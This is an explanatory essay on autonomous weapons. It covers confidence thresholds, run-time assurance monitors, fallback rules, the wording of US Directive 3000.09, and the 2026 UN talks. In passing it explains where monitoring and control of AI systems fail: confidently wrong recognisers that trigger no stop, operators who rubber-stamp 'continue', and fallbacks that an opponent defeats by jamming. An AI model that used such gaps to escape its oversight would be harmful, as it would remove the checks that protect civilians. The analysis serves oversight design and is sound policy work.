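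The rule depends on the system estimating p correctly, and unfamiliar conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. A system that reports 90% passes the 80% threshold. If it is right only 25% of the time, as the Air Force's program was, the expected harm is 0.75 × 4, or 3, from attacking and 0.25 from holding fire. Attacking is then expected to do 12 times as much harm as waiting, even though the policy is sound and the system applied it exactly.

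Santoro anticipates the objection that war is too varied for planners to foresee every condition. He answers that if a situation is too new for an extensively trained model, a single person under extreme pressure is unlikely to handle it better. In such cases he trusts rules that people made calmly in advance.

That answer is strong when the person sees only what the machine sees, but weaker when the person has other information. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could check a report against the intelligence behind it, and an air-defence officer might know from the radio that a damaged friendly aircraft is on its way home. Planners can't write a rule for a condition they didn't foresee, so a consistent system will repeat its mistake every time the condition occurs. People under stress vary more, so some will do worse, but they are less likely to all fail in the same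 way.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for human judgement in ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context to judge which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer objects to confuse them. His own experience gives some support to both sides. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he wouldn't have let it decide.

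System-wide monitoring can reveal a pattern only after enough events. Suppose planners had expected Patriot to make an error in 2% of its engagements. The chance of two or more errors in 11 engagements would then have been about 2%, so the second shootdown would have been good evidence that something was wrong, but three airmen were dead by then. Monitoring works better for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, provided someone finds out which were wrong. Monitors can also look for unfamiliar inputs before any attack, though they may miss a single new object.

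Legal writers have reached a similar position. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. If a fighter pilot orders an uncrewed aircraft to perform a manoeuvre and it deviates to deal with a sudden threat, people can reasonably disagree about whether the pilot was in the loop. The label also sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be. DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control at several stages of development and use.

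This approach gives more responsibility to the officials who buy and maintain the software, and their instructions have gaps. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. The guidance covered cybersecurity consistently, but was weak or missing on how to control training data, when to retrain a model and what to do when performance declines. Real programme offices may fill these gaps themselves, but Lugo and Davis found that this leads to inconsistent local interpretation.

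The two camps agree more than their starting points suggest. ARI would also require each system to come with a document describing its training data, its known failures, the conditions in which testers validated it and the uses for which it is unsuitable. This requirement is a form of design-level control, and it would give an operator a reason to distrust a high-confidence label where the system was not validated or is unsuitable.

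### Fallbacks and run-time assurance

A fallback determines what happens when neither the main software nor a person can safely continue. Search notes that conventional drones follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact with the pilot, so the crew knows in advance what the aircraft will do.

Run-time assurance extends this to software that engineers can't fully check. A complex controller, perhaps a learned one, normally runs the system. A separate monitor tracks a few quantities it can measure reliably, such as position and speed. If the system is about to leave its safe limits, the monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

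Suppose a hypothetical drone can hover and must not cross a boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second and can slow by 4 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 4), or 50 metres. If the monitor checks its position every half second, the drone may cover another 10 metres before the switch. The monitor must therefore act when the drone is at least 60 metres from the boundary, whatever the complex controller would do next. Engineers can prove that this works without understanding the complex controller.

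US Air Force F-16s have carried a related system since 2014 that protects the aircraft if the pilot fails. It compares the predicted flight path with a map of the ground. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

In Search's test flight, a person did the monitor's job. The software had to keep the aircraft at a set height and speed inside an area on a map. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. He succeeded with a simple task, a prepared alternative and an expert on call, and he warns that those conditions will not exist in combat. A fighter pilot intercepting an enemy might have time to give an uncrewed aircraft only one command every five minutes.

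These methods work well for enforcing limits on place, height, speed and the number of shots. They can't confirm what a target is, because no simple and fully checked program can tell a launcher from a lorry in all conditions. If one existed, engineers would use it as the main recogniser. Run-time assurance could have kept a drone inside its assigned area, but it would not have stopped it from attacking an ambulance there.

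The fallback also needs a safe state to return to. For an attack drone, holding fire is usually safe, because the drone can circle, return or crash in an empty field, and the usual result is a missed target. If wrongly attacking civilians is 20 times as bad as missing a lorry, the threshold formula requires about 95% certainty before an attack, so doubt is a good reason to hold fire.

In air defence the same formula can favour firing. Suppose a wrong launch would kill an aircrew of two, and a real missile would kill 30 people in a barracks. Firing then causes fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of a real missile is above 2/32, or about 6%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the chance that the missile misses or that another battery stops it. They still show why designers can't copy a drone's fallback into an air-defence battery. If unfamiliar conditions leave the chance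 anywhere from 1% to 90%, neither firing nor holding fire is safe.

Air-defence planners have more limited options. The system could require approval before firing at aircraft-like tracks while still firing automatically at tracks that only a ballistic missile could produce. A neighbouring battery could take over part of the defence. Crews need to practise any such arrangement, because Patriot's standby procedure in 2003 was also a safeguard, and it caused an ordinary order to have fatal results.

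An opponent can also exploit a fallback. If a drone abandons its attack whenever it loses its link, the opponent can protect the target just by jamming the link. This makes a "stop when in doubt" rule harder to maintain in war than it seems in peacetime.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The 2023 version of the US policy on autonomy in weapons includes a rule for fallbacks. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must ["terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input"](Department of Defense) before it continues.

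 The requirement applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike.

The Department of Defense's original 2012 text limited only the time an engagement could take and required systems to "seek" input from a human operator. The 2023 text changed "seek" to "obtain", so an unanswered request is no longer enough. It also added the limit on area and allowed for other limits (Scharre, 2023). But the revision weakened the sentence that introduces these requirements. Measures once had to "ensure" that weapons met them, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, with no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

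The fallback clause takes effect only if the system can detect that it has exceeded a constraint, which is easy for some constraints and very hard for others.

| Situation | What the system can measure | Does the clause take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone reaches the edge of its area | Its position | Yes, unless jamming has corrupted the position |
| An attack takes too long | The time | Yes |
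| Snow covers the ground | The weather, if designers provided for it | Only if planners made snow a limit |
| A recogniser confidently labels an ambulance as a launcher | Nothing unusual | No |

The last row contains the most dangerous failures of a learned system. When a recogniser is confident in a wrong answer, it reports no difficulty and so doesn't stop or ask for help. Likewise, the Tornado's descent met Patriot's stored criteria, and the computer detected no error. An out-of-distribution detector could trigger a request for help in some of these cases, but the clause doesn't require one. Another provision requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, which makes testers responsible for finding such failures beforehand.

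Asking for input also works only if the operator has a working link, understands the situation and has enough time, and if the engagement can pause while the operator thinks. A drone over a quiet road may meet all these conditions, while an air-defence battery facing a missile may meet none, and there people can die under either permitted response, stopping or waiting. The clause also sets no standard for the input, so a detached operator who presses "continue" after one second would appear to satisfy it.

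Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive still allows the Pentagon to waive some senior reviews of autonomous weapons and leaves important terms ambiguous. According to Search, the directive is too general to set limits for individual parts of a system, and those limits should go in manuals for the crews.

The Pentagon may already be replacing the text. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave it 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That period ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by December 2026, and it is unclear whether it has finished one.

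Other guidance has moved towards monitoring. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not published. The Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the armed forces do what the chapter foresees, more people will monitor machines that act first, the role in which experiments found people least likely to notice a failure.

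### The UN talks

International law already requires anyone attacking with autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that these rules are hard to apply because a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Unfamiliar conditions make this worse, because the person can no longer use the weapon's past behaviour to predict its next attack.

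States have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

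Some delegations at the UN talks refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said it was watered down.

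The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and still wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover much of what happens outside a system's training conditions, but states would have to agree on how to test for unpredictability. A weapon that was predictable in every condition its owner tried can still be unpredictable in a new one. The experts would have to decide which conditions a state must test, who may see the results and whether a weapon may be used outside the tested conditions. They have until 2028, and armed forces can keep fielding new systems in the meantime.
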